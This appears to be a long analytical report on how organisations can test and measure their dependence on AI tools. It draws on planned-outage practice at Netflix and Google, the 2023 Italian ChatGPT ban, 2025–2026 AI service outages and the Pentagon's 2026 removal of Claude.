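METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers and found that the median respondent would give up 29% of their salary for a month to keep their AI tools. METR calls this weak evidence because an AI model estimated the salaries, some answers exceeded 100% of pay, and nobody had to give up anything. It suggests that a future survey should actually take away some respondents' access for a month. For example, researchers could make each person a random cash offer and remove the tools only if the offer meets the lowest amount that person said they would accept. People would then have no reason to exaggerate.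 Researchers could also see what those who lost access delivered during a month without AI.

In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026), participants each had eight hours of active working time to make the same piece of software run faster. Each used one of two Anthropic models, chosen at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because everyone had AI and the same task, nobody could hold back the tasks they most wanted AI for. The design can show what a team would lose by returning to an older model, but not how it would manage without AI. METR expects work without AI to become more expensive to study as the extra effort it requires grows.

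### Short deliberate interruptions

Software engineers often test for dependence by making part of a live system fail on purpose, a practice called fault injection or chaos engineering. Netflix runs on many small programs that call one another. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of one that records where each viewer stopped watching. If that program fails, people should lose their place but still be able to start a film.

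To check this, Netflix's testing platform makes every request to that program fail for a random 1% of users and uses another random 1% as a control group. Engineers set up two small, identical copies of the servers that send those requests, one for each group, so that the groups differ only in the failure. They then compare how many videos each group starts, along with error rates and server load. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (2017) describes a similar 30-minute test, with only 0.15% of requests in each group, in which the tester checks that the fallback answers the failed requests.

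Netflix does this because fallbacks run so rarely that nobody can be sure they still work. When its software can't load personal recommendations, for instance, it should show a list of popular titles, but a fault in that code could go unnoticed for months. Basiri and colleagues can also slow a program down instead of stopping it. This matters for AI tools too, because a tool that takes four minutes to answer may do more harm than one that is plainly off, since staff keep waiting for it.

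Such experiments can hurt real customers, so Netflix runs them only on weekdays between nine and five, when engineers are there to respond. They stop automatically if too many customers have trouble, and concurrent experiments together may affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region.

The same technique would show whether the claims office's software offers staff a blank form when the AI tool fails, or freezes. It would not show whether the office has enough people to do the work without the tool. If the tool fails for 1% of cases, the 50 staff have only ten cases a day to decide by hand between them, and they will hardly notice. A list of popular titles can serve a million viewers about as easily as a thousand, but staff can decide only a limited number of cases a day. To find that limit, the office has to remove the tool from most of its work.

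### Chubby and the planned outage

Google's best-known planned outages involved an internal system called Chubby. Programs on thousands of machines used it to agree on basic facts, such as which copy of a database was in charge. They also came to use it as a directory for finding one another, which its designers had not expected. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, the 2006 paper that introduced it, lists 61 outages over a few weeks at a sample of Chubby installations. All but nine lasted less than 30 seconds, too short to make much difference to most applications.

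One Chubby installation, called global, was especially reliable because its five copies ran in widely separated parts of the world. It failed so rarely that the owners of other services began to rely on it as if it would never fail. Many developers had written applications that crashed when Chubby switched to a backup machine. When global Chubby did go down, other services consistently went down with it, and people outside Google could see many of these failures. Marc Alvidrez, a Google engineer, wrote that its high reliability had given a false sense of security.

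The engineers responded by treating their reliability target as what Google's *Embracing Risk* calls "both a minimum and a maximum". Each quarter, the team checked how much downtime real failures had caused. If global Chubby had done better than its target, they deliberately took it down for some of the remaining allowed downtime. With a target of 99.99%, for example, a 90-day quarter allows about 13 minutes of downtime. If real failures had caused 2 minutes, the engineers could have taken Chubby down for up to about 11 more. If real failures had caused all 13, they would not have needed a deliberate outage, because every team that depended on Chubby would already have discovered the dependence.

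Under this rule, the planned outage never causes more downtime than users had agreed to accept, so the owner of a service that breaks can't fairly complain. Because the outages happen regularly, they also expose a new dependency soon after someone creates it, while it is still easy to undo.

Google applied the same idea to the test servers that had caused consternation. Ross and Rensin write that the servers' owners now send out a warning every quarter and then block every service except the few on an approved list. The block lasts for several hours unless a major problem appears, in which case the owners can quickly lift it. Afterwards they have a list of all the services that use the servers inappropriately, and they help the owners of those services move to something more suitable.

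An outage of minutes or hours is long enough to show which software depends on which, but too short to test the claims office, where staff could simply wait out a 13-minute outage. To turn its tool off for two eight-hour days in a quarter of 500 working hours, the office could promise staff no more than 96.8% availability. It could also schedule the test days as planned outages and count them separately. Google once did something similar with the website where advertisers managed their campaigns. Most advertisers worked in business hours, so Google allowed regular maintenance outages and did not count them as unplanned downtime.

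Hospitals rehearse for the loss of their electronic records in a similar way. Staff on a ward switch to paper order forms and a printed or read-only copy of each patient's medicines, pass on test results by phone, and type everything back into the system afterwards. Testers should include that last step, since the ward has to do it while also treating new patients, and a copying mistake could affect someone's care days later. The drill is only a partial model for AI, because losing the record deprives staff of information about the patient, while losing an AI tool usually leaves them with the information but without help in reading it. A hospital whose staff normally see the record only through an AI summary should test for both kinds of loss.

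### Rehearsing a break with the supplier

In the most demanding test, the organization works as if the supplier had gone for good. It can rehearse switching to another supplier's model or returning to people and older software, and it should test these separately. To test a switch to another model, it connects the new model, adapts the instructions written for the old one, and checks the new model's answers on cases the organization has already decided. It then moves real work over in stages, perhaps 5% of cases, then half, then all, and keeps all of it on the new model for at least one full business cycle, including the end of the month.

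The most useful result is the number of days the move takes. For the claims office, one extra day can determine whether any customer gets a late answer. A rehearsal may also reveal that the office has no right to export its past drafts, or that only one employee understands the settings. Even if the move succeeds, the new model may be worse than the old one. The office can measure the difference with METR's method of giving people the same work and randomly assigning them one of the two models.

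A rehearsal still makes the organization look better prepared than it is, because the old supplier remains available to answer questions and the new one has only one customer to connect. If a large supplier really disappeared, thousands of firms would ask its competitors for capacity in the same week.

### A protocol for a planned outage

The claims office could plan its first full outage as follows.

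| Decision | What the claims office decides |
|---|---|
| Service and tolerance | Staff decide every case by the end of the second working day after it arrives |
| Result needed to pass | At least 600 cases a day by hand, enough for a five-day outage with no late case |
| Measures | Cases per hour worked, overtime, errors in a blind recheck, age of the oldest open case |
| Duration | Two working days |
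| Timing | An ordinary Tuesday and Wednesday, then a second test in the busiest month |
| Warning | Staff know the three-month period but not the date; supervisors and the technical team know both |
| Stopping rule | One named person restores the tool if the midday count is below 75 cases or a customer is at risk of harm |
| Protection | Urgent cases keep the tool, and supervisors can turn it on for any single customer |

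The manager should write all this down before the test. Otherwise, a manager who sees 450 cases a day may decide afterwards that 400 was always enough. The required 600 comes from the earlier calculation about a five-day outage. Fifty people clearing 8 cases each a day would reach only 400, so the manager should expect the team to fall short. The test is still worth running because it measures the shortfall and shows whether errors also rise.

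The office can try an outage of at most two days without relying on its fallback to protect customers. The tool may have almost no room to spare when it comes back, so the technical team must first practise turning it off and on again. If staff clear 6 cases each, the test also leaves 1,400 cases waiting after two days, and the office needs 14 more working days to catch up. Customers wait an extra 11,200 case-days in total, although no decision is late.

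The stopping rule has to use a measure that staff can see early. If the office waited for the first late case in a longer outage, it would have no warning until the end of the third day, when 2,100 cases were already in the queue. The number of cases decided by midday gives a much earlier warning. Netflix had the same problem on a shorter timescale. Its usual measurements were about five minutes old, so it built a separate feed that counts successful and failed video starts every second.

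One person must also have clear authority to end the test because, as Liu and colleagues point out, detecting a problem has limited value when nobody may act on it. That person should not need the test to succeed, and should not have to justify stopping it on the day.

Keeping the tool for urgent cases protects the people who could suffer most from a delay, but then the office doesn't learn how it would handle those cases without it. A parallel team can test this by working on copies of urgent files while the real decisions go out as usual.

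### False passes

Suppose each of the 50 staff can clear 6 cases in a normal eight-hour day without AI. Small differences from normal conditions during the test can change the test's forecast a lot.

| What happens during the test | Cases cleared a day | Predicted backlog after five days |
|---|---|---|
| Staff work normally | 300 | 3,500 |
| Everyone stays two hours late | 375 | 3,125 |
| Ten people secretly use another AI tool | 460 | 2,700 |
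| Staff are still finding the old forms | 200 | 4,000 |
| Staff work slowly to get the tool back | 250 | 3,750 |

People often try harder when they know a test is under way and will end soon. They may be able to work late for two evenings but not for two weeks. The manager can correct for this by dividing the number of cases by the hours people worked, which gives 0.75 cases an hour whether or not they stay late. A longer test would also show how much they slow down as they tire.

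Secret use of other AI tools is harder to detect. Glean, which sells AI software to employers, surveyed workers who reported that AI improved both the speed and the quality of their work. It found that 54% of them used unapproved tools or broke the rules for approved ones, and 36% hid how much AI was helping them. Glean has a commercial interest in the subject, but even a much lower share would distort a test. In the table, ten people with a tool as good as the official one raise the office's output by more than half. The office should block other AI services on its own machines, but staff can still use their phones, so it should also promise not to punish anyone and ask staff anonymously afterwards whether they used other tools. If the aim is only to test the loss of one supplier, another approved AI tool is a legitimate fallback, and the office should record who used it.

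A short test can pass because the harm has not had time to appear. After one day without the tool, the claims office has 700 cases waiting but no late ones. A manager who looked only at late cases would conclude that the office can do without the tool. Testers can avoid this mistake by measuring the rate of work and calculating what would happen over a longer outage, or by running a longer test once that is safe. Similarly, Chubby's many interruptions of under 30 seconds gave little indication of what a longer one would do.

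A test run in a quiet week is also misleading. If only 300 cases arrive each day, 50 people can decide them all by hand and no queue forms. The manager should compare the number of cases they decide per day with the number that arrive per day in the busiest month. If people would run out of work during the test, the manager can give them stored copies of old cases to decide.

The protocol tells staff which three-month period the test will fall in but not the date, because with a week's warning they can clear their backlog, postpone holidays and ask a retired colleague to come in. The people who protect customers should always know the date. A warning does little damage if the aim is only to find out what depends on the system. Google's test-server owners, for example, warn everyone and still find services that should not be there.

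Finally, the office may pass because its standby tool takes over, even though both tools use the same supplier's model. The earlier calculations showed why the office should remove the shared model. The technical team can do this by blocking every connection to that supplier from the office's own network. The block is easy to reverse and doesn't affect the supplier's other customers. Netflix generally takes a similar approach, making requests fail in the program that sends them while the program that would have answered keeps running.

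### False failures

A test can also make an organization look more dependent than it is. On the first day without AI, people may have forgotten their passwords for the old software or where to find the forms. In the table this cuts output from 300 cases to 200, and a manager who tested for only one day would mistake the drop for a permanent one. The manager can check output hour by hour to see whether it is still rising, run the test for several days, or repeat it a few months later. If the second test starts at 300, the main problem was unfamiliarity, and a short practice session every few months may be enough.

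However, if patients need an answer within hours, the manager should use the lower figure from the first day. For routine claims that can wait a week, the settled rate is a better guide.

Staff who want their tool back have a reason to exaggerate how much they need it. They may do this without being dishonest, by giving up on hard cases a little sooner or by remembering the worst hour of the day. The manager should rely on the number of cases completed and a blind check of their quality, and treat complaints as a separate finding about what staff prefer. The manager can also compare the results with those of a parallel team that has nothing to gain from the test, or with records of how fast the same people worked before they had the tool, although a drop since then could also come from lost skill.

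The manager can change staff incentives to help tell whether people are reluctant or unable to do the work. Suppose the office clears 250 cases on the first settled day and 300 on the second, when it offers a bonus for each correct decision and keeps working hours the same. Staff evidently already had the skill to decide the extra 50 cases. If the bonus makes no difference, the limit is more likely to be skill, procedures or the number of people, and paying staff to put up with the inconvenience won't remove it.

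## What happened when AI services suddenly became unavailable?

An unexpected outage avoids many of the distortions of a planned test. Nobody picked the date, cleared the backlog beforehand or chose whether to take part, so the result is closer to what would happen in a real emergency.

A sudden loss also makes it easier to separate the effect of AI from the traits of the people who use it. Early adopters may be more skilled or motivated than others, in which case their output would differ even without AI. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues point out in *Beyond Code* (2025) that a ban or an outage affects early and late adopters on the same day.

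Output can still change for unrelated reasons, such as a public holiday. Researchers therefore compare people who lost the service with similar people who kept it, using a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (affected group after − affected group before) − (unaffected group after − unaffected group before)

Suppose Italian programmers go from 10 code changes a week to 9 when they lose a chatbot, while French programmers, who still have it, go from 10 to 9.5. Half of the Italian drop would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of losing the chatbot is half a change a week, or 5% of the Italians' usual output. This estimate is right only if both groups' output would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether it did in earlier weeks. They can also repeat the analysis as if the loss had happened on an earlier date, which should show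 no effect.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

In late March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there on March 31 and restored it on April 28, after adding age checks and letting users object to the use of their data for training. The order surprised almost everyone, and Italian programmers complained online that they had lost an essential part of their daily routine.

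Programmers' measured output in Italy hardly changed in the first week of the country's ChatGPT ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, collected the public activity of more than 36,000 people in Italy, Austria, France and Spain on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared Monday to Thursday before the ban with Monday to Thursday after it. On an average day, about 23% of users produced any measured output. The ban raised this share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% range from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 2.1, so a large overall drop in this measure is unlikely. However, users in Italy became nearly a third less likely to do one routine task, closing an issue, which is a reported bug or a request for a change.

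Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The improvement then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers that beginners could not recognize. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also say ChatGPT may have been a distraction.

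An earlier version of the same study, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), had a much more dramatic headline finding, that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban. The figure refers only to releases, the finished versions of a program that developers publish for others to install. Among users who listed an employer or other organization, about 2.4% published a release on a given day, and the ban cut this by 1.2 percentage points. Three broader measures of their activity did not change significantly, and neither did any of the four measures for users who listed no organization.

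One significant result out of eight is weak evidence. Even if the ban had no effect, eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time. The 2024 version replaces the earlier one, covers more than four times as many users and does not rely on releases.

Bonabi and colleagues studied the same ban over a longer period and found a moderate loss of output. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. They measured output as the total number of projects people started, code changes they saved and changes they proposed for other projects. Output in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban (95% range roughly 2% to 10%) and returned to its earlier level once ChatGPT was back. Italians also took up new programming languages 8.4% less often, though this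 estimate is less certain.

The two studies reach different conclusions about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that the quarter of users with the newest accounts produced 15.2% less during the ban, while more experienced users showed no significant change. They criticize Kreitmeir and Raschky for looking at only a few days, but that can't fully explain the difference, because Bonabi and colleagues' own estimate for the first week alone is a fall of 7.9%. The studies also define beginners differently and use different comparison countries. Bonabi and colleagues count how much people did, while Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly record whether they did anything on a given day, but report a similar pattern when they use counts. The ban probably reduced public coding by less than a tenth, if at all, and its effect on beginners is unsettled.

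Neither study could tell who had used ChatGPT, so a small average effect can hide a larger one among users. If only a third of Italian programmers had used it, a 6.4% fall overall would mean a fall of about 19% among users. This may be one reason why natural experiments such as the ban generally find smaller effects than controlled trials. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) attributes this pattern to the difficulty of fitting AI into real work. In the trials it reviewed, AI raised productivity by 20% to 60% in controlled settings and by 15% to 30% in workplaces.

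Many programmers also had a way around the ban. Google searches jumped in Italy for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that then mainly completed lines of code, kept working. Bonabi and colleagues checked the launch dates of the chatbots Claude and Bard and found that neither had yet reached Europe, although Kreitmeir and Raschky write that both were available.

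Bonabi and colleagues separated projects by programming language to see whether people had switched from ChatGPT to Copilot. Output fell by 5.2% in projects that used only languages Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in those that used only other languages. They consider these results similar and conclude that few people switched. The smaller fall in the first group is what one would expect if Copilot had replaced some of ChatGPT's help, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell whether it did.

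### Companies, analysts and traders

Investors seem to have expected the ban to hurt some companies. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in the European Union and in the United Kingdom. Over the four weeks, shares in Italian information and professional services firms, whose staff do a lot of work that ChatGPT can help with, did about 9% worse than the comparison predicted. The Italian market as a whole did not move significantly.

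But a company is unlikely to lose 9% of its value by working without a chatbot for a month. The share prices also did not recover much in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors were still unsure about future regulation. The fall is therefore better evidence of investors' long-term expectations than of how the companies coped in April.

The same researchers also studied 177 financial analysts who followed 112 Italian companies. This study comes closer to a removal test, because analysts produce forecasts that other people use. About a third of the analysts had Italian office phone numbers and so had probably lost access to ChatGPT. The rest worked abroad and still had it. Since both groups followed the same companies, news about a company can't explain a difference between them. Relative to the analysts abroad, those in Italy became 10.9%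 less likely to issue at least one forecast on a company in a given month.

In the published version of their study, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) also ran the analysts' reports through software that detects AI-written text. Analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban, and their forecasts became less accurate. The negative effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports had looked more like AI-assisted writing. This is the most convincing evidence from Italy that people lost a tool they were using and did less and worse work as a result. It doesn't establish dependence, because the study sets no minimum number of forecasts that clients need.

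Even an outage of a few hours can have a measurable effect. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, found that trading in US shares fell significantly when ChatGPT was down. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, they identified eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours. Volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level. The outages came on different days and at different times, so regular trading patterns are unlikely to explain the drop.

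The drop in trading began only about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to interpret information and not to place orders. The drop was larger for companies that had published news that day and for those with more short-term institutional investors.

Small investors also seem to have used ChatGPT. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a study in which their trades began to match an AI-based measure of market sentiment almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, and stopped matching it during outages. Both studies are good evidence of use but poor evidence of dependence, because an investor can usually wait two hours to buy a share without failing anyone who relies on them.

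### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, and did so that evening. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

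This tested the loss of one new model version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that all its other models stayed available, so customers could go back to the model they had used the week before. Three days is too short for an organization to cut its staff or forget how it used to work.

Anthropic apologized to customers for the disruption, but no study seems to have measured what they lost. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of people who use their AI. That compliance work is a burden the order imposes, but it is different from failing to deliver a service.

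The episode is more useful as a warning that a model can disappear with little notice. OpenAI announces retirement dates for its models, but Fable 5 disappeared within hours. Moving to a second supplier might not help if a similar order covered that supplier's models too. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A firm preparing for such an order should therefore keep a fallback that does not require the newest models.

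### Outages in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary outages are much more common and much shorter. Outage.Report's *Is Claude down?*, a page that tracks users' complaints, listed 17 Claude incidents in the 12 months to August 2026. They lasted 49 minutes on average and 14 hours in total. The true total is probably higher, since Anthropic's own figures for its API work out to nearly 12 hours of downtime in 90 days.

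On a day with one 49-minute failure, staff at the claims office described earlier could still clear about 1,030 cases, more than the 1,000 that arrive. A five-day outage would make the office miss its deadlines, but its manager could experience all 17 incidents, one at a time, without learning that the office depends on the tool to meet them.

On November 18, 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other major online services. A standby AI tool that also relied on Cloudflare could have failed at the same time.

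On March 2, 2026, thousands of people could not reach Claude. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude hit by widespread service outage (updated)* (2026) puts Anthropic's first notice at 11:49 UTC and a fix at 15:25. According to Business Today's *Anthropic’s Claude AI faces service disruption, thousands report outage* (2026), about 75% of complaints concerned the chat service and 12% concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic first said that the API was working and the problem was with logging in, but it also found faults in some API functions. For part of that day, a company's own software may have been able to use Claude while its employees could not.

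On September 29, 2026, an outage hit Anthropic's chat service, API and agents at the same time. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) records that errors began at 14:00 UTC and that most services had recovered by 14:59. The first public notice came at 14:21, so a customer who relied on the status page would have waited 21 minutes before starting a fallback. Some messages from that hour may not have been saved, so people might have had to work out what was missing.

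Suppliers can measure failed requests exactly. On June 4, 2026, GitHub (2026) recorded about 36,800 failed requests for Copilot to review code. The failures lasted 85 minutes, and on average 81.6% of requests failed. But we can't tell from this count how many reviews were missed, because one developer may have tried five times, another may have asked a colleague, and a third may have waited until the service recovered.

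A Copilot outage on January 13 better illustrates the effect of shared suppliers. It began with a configuration error during a model update. GitHub reversed the change, but full recovery took longer because OpenAI, which supplies models to Copilot, was also having problems.

Press coverage of outages often includes much larger numbers that aren't based on any data. When Claude failed on February 24, 2026, the startup founder Yuchen Jin wrote, without having measured anything, that productivity across Silicon Valley had dropped by 90%. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* repeats the figure in its headline, although the article describes the remark as a joke. Jin also wrote that he had not typed a line of code in two months, which is a more serious observation but concerns only one person. Monitoring sites logged 4,700 error reports at the peak,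 but a count of complaints doesn't measure how much work people failed to finish.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) used diaries to study how knowledge workers experience going without language models. Diaries are a good way to learn which tasks people find hard or put off, but an employer also needs to know whether customers got what they were owed. No study appears to have measured this for any 2026 outage.

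### From chatbots to agents

An organization that uses AI agents for whole tasks can't use the results from 2023 to predict how it would cope today. A programmer in April 2023 typically asked ChatGPT a question, read the answer and copied the useful parts. Without ChatGPT, they lost some advice and had to type more. Retained capability was almost intact because ChatGPT had been public for only four months, which gave employers little time to cut jobs because of it and programmers little time to forget how to work alone.

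A coding agent can read a project, change its files, test the result and save it. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) found nearly 7.8 million saved code changes on GitHub that named Claude as a co-author, from 185,517 people over 13 months. If such an agent stops halfway through a task, someone has to work out what it has done before continuing. They may also be out of practice, or have taken on more projects than they can manage alone.

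The amount of work at stake has grown too. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers, estimates that code-completion tools increased the number of code changes developers saved by 40%, interactive agents by 140% and autonomous agents by 180%. If developers went back to their old output, losing code completion would cut their code changes by 29%, and losing autonomous agents would cut them by 64%. Both figures are far above the 6.4% that Bonabi and colleagues found in Italy.

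Customers would probably notice a smaller loss than 64%, because Demirer and colleagues also found that the gains shrink sharply between writing code and delivering finished software. But a firm that has cut staff since adopting agents could end up producing less than it did before it adopted them.

Substitutes have also improved. Italian programmers had few other chatbots in 2023, but a firm that loses one supplier's agent today may be able to switch to another's within hours if it has prepared. So losing one supplier could do less harm than the growth in AI use suggests. Losing all agents for months could do far more, but none of these episodes tested that. Programmers in Italy still had Copilot, Fable 5's users still had older Claude models, and people caught in an outage could usually try a competitor or wait.

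Researchers could learn more from the next long outage. Claude Code automatically adds Claude's name to the changes it saves, so they could identify its regular users on GitHub and compare them with people who use another company's agent. They should count all the changes each person saves, with and without AI, and keep counting for several weeks afterward to see how much of the missing work people make up. An employer could also compare the times of the outage with its records of missed deadlines.

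## What did the Pentagon's removal of Claude show?

In 2026 the US Department of Defense spent about seven months removing Claude from its systems, and for part of that time was also using it in a war with Iran. Unlike an outage, the removal was deliberate and meant to last, and journalists followed much of it.

The removal arose from a dispute over what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on any lawful use. When talks failed in late February, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk.

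### How officials discovered the dependence

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, traces the discovery to the US raid in early January that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), Anthropic later asked Palantir, a military software supplier, whether Claude was used in the raid. Anthropic calls the question routine, but Michael took it as a threat to the military's access to Claude. He wondered what would happen if the software stopped working during the next operation and raised this with Hegseth, in what he describes as "a whoa moment for the whole leadership".

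Michael had run a removal test in his head, and it revealed that the Pentagon had no fallback for Claude in classified work. A map of suppliers could have shown this months earlier. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts for advanced AI models to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. But Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) explains that Claude was the only leading model on the classified networks, partly because it was the easiest to install on the Amazon cloud systems that the military used most.

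Michael is not a neutral witness, since he led the negotiations and the danger of a sudden cut-off became central to the government's case in court. But other officials also behaved as if Claude would be hard to replace. In mid-February one told Axios that any break would require "an orderly replacement" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Officials also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to keep using Claude without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the government was calling Claude both a security risk and essential to national security.

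### Three deadlines

Reports of the phase-out give different deadlines because the Pentagon restarted the countdown twice. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traces the changes through internal memos.

| Start of the phase-out | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, February 27 | Six months | August 27 |
| First memo, March 6 | 180 days | September 2 |
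| Second memo, April 2 | 180 days | September 29 |

The last date applied across the department, and the Pentagon's official website for reporting compliance confirms it. The two memos are almost identical, except that the second no longer calls Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk.

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed both. The March memo, quoted in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, allowed exemptions for mission-critical work that directly supports national security operations and for which "no viable alternative exists". Only Davies could grant an exemption, and units had to submit a plan for reducing the risk with their request. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that Davies told officials to start with the systems behind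 critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence.

The exemption comes close to the definition of a load-bearing system, but it sets no minimum level of service and no deadline for having an alternative ready. A list of the exemptions would therefore be the best available guide to where the Pentagon thought it could not manage without Claude, but no public report seems to give even their number. The procedure also depended on having months available, which an emergency shutdown would not allow.

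The Pentagon replaced Claude in stages. On May 1, it signed agreements with seven AI companies to put their systems on classified networks (Martin 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). In August, Michael told Breitbart that the department had deleted over 90% of Anthropic's software and would finish by the end of September (cited in Harici, *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September*). On September 10, he told reporters that about 90% of the move off Anthropic was complete (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

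These two figures don't show that the work stalled, because the first referred to all the department's systems and the second came up in a discussion of classified ones. Michael also didn't explain what he was counting. If nine of ten systems have moved but the tenth handles half the workload, the job is 90% complete measured by systems but only 50% complete measured by workload.

The end date is also uncertain. In early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude, and on October 11 Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the Pentagon had already replaced it. But sources told the BBC that Claude had still been in Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, the week before the Pentagon's statement. Michael had said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". Both accounts could be true if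 most users had switched while some part of the software still used Claude, but nobody has published enough detail to settle the question.

### Why an inventory had to come first

The Pentagon could not just order everyone to delete Claude, because it did not know where Claude was being used. In late February, Defense One reported that the Pentagon was asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's products. On February 25 it also asked the large contractors Boeing and Lockheed Martin to assess their reliance on Claude, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fortune (2026) quotes Lockheed as later saying that it expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. If Lockheed's own assessment is right, it had the flexibility that the Pentagon lacked.

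Smaller contractors later faced a similar request. On July 9 the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems, report it by August 1 and remove it by September 1. These uses were hard to find because software companies build on one another's products. A contractor might buy a program for summarizing documents without knowing that it sends each document to Claude. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that companies would struggle to certify that they had removed everything made by Anthropic, including open-source code, from their entire supply chain.

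Removing Claude before finding these connections could have stopped work that nobody knew relied on it. Managers also learned from the inventory where they needed a replacement and where they might have to request an exemption. Google's engineers found hidden users of their test servers by blocking access for a few hours, but doing this to systems the Pentagon was using in a war would have been much riskier. Asking people to report their use was safer, although it would miss any use they did not know about.

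The inventory also started late. The Air Force did not issue its own order until May 21, seven weeks after the second memo, and that order was less than a page long. By the time the laboratory sent its July notice, 98 of the 180 days had passed. Some contractors had heard earlier, but judging by the dates, much of the delay probably came from passing instructions down the hierarchy.

### What made the removal slow

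A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing the model itself was simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Most of the work was getting the new model approved and changing what people had built around the old one.

Any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Air Force Times that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there takes many months. Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) reports that Michael gave a similar explanation for why he could not just turn on a few other models in February.

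People had also written prompts and automated workflows specifically for Claude. These had to work with a replacement model that might interpret the same instruction differently or format its answer differently. People familiar with the dispute told Defense One that staff would have to change how they fed data into the models, reconsider how they shared data with intelligence agencies that also used Claude, and check that the replacements worked as expected. Some developers had built agents that sifted through large amounts of data and expected to lose them in the switch.

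Replacing Claude could have been even harder if it had been carrying out attacks rather than summarizing information. Kahn described its role on the classified networks as closer to that of a chatbot than of an agent acting on its own. It sat on top of existing software and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

Maven had several of these problems. It used many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code. One person familiar with the system told Air Force Times that Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software. If Michael's account is right, Palantir finished well before the deadline. Palantir had a strong reason to hurry, because its Maven-related contracts were potentially worth more than $1 billion.

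Staff also had to learn the new models' weaknesses. An analyst might know from experience that Claude sometimes drops dates from long reports, and so always check them. If its replacement tends to confuse place names instead, the analyst may keep checking dates and miss the new errors. Kahn worried that, for this reason, people would be slightly more likely to trust AI output too much in the early stages. The risk would be greatest for those who had used Claude most and built the most elaborate workflows.

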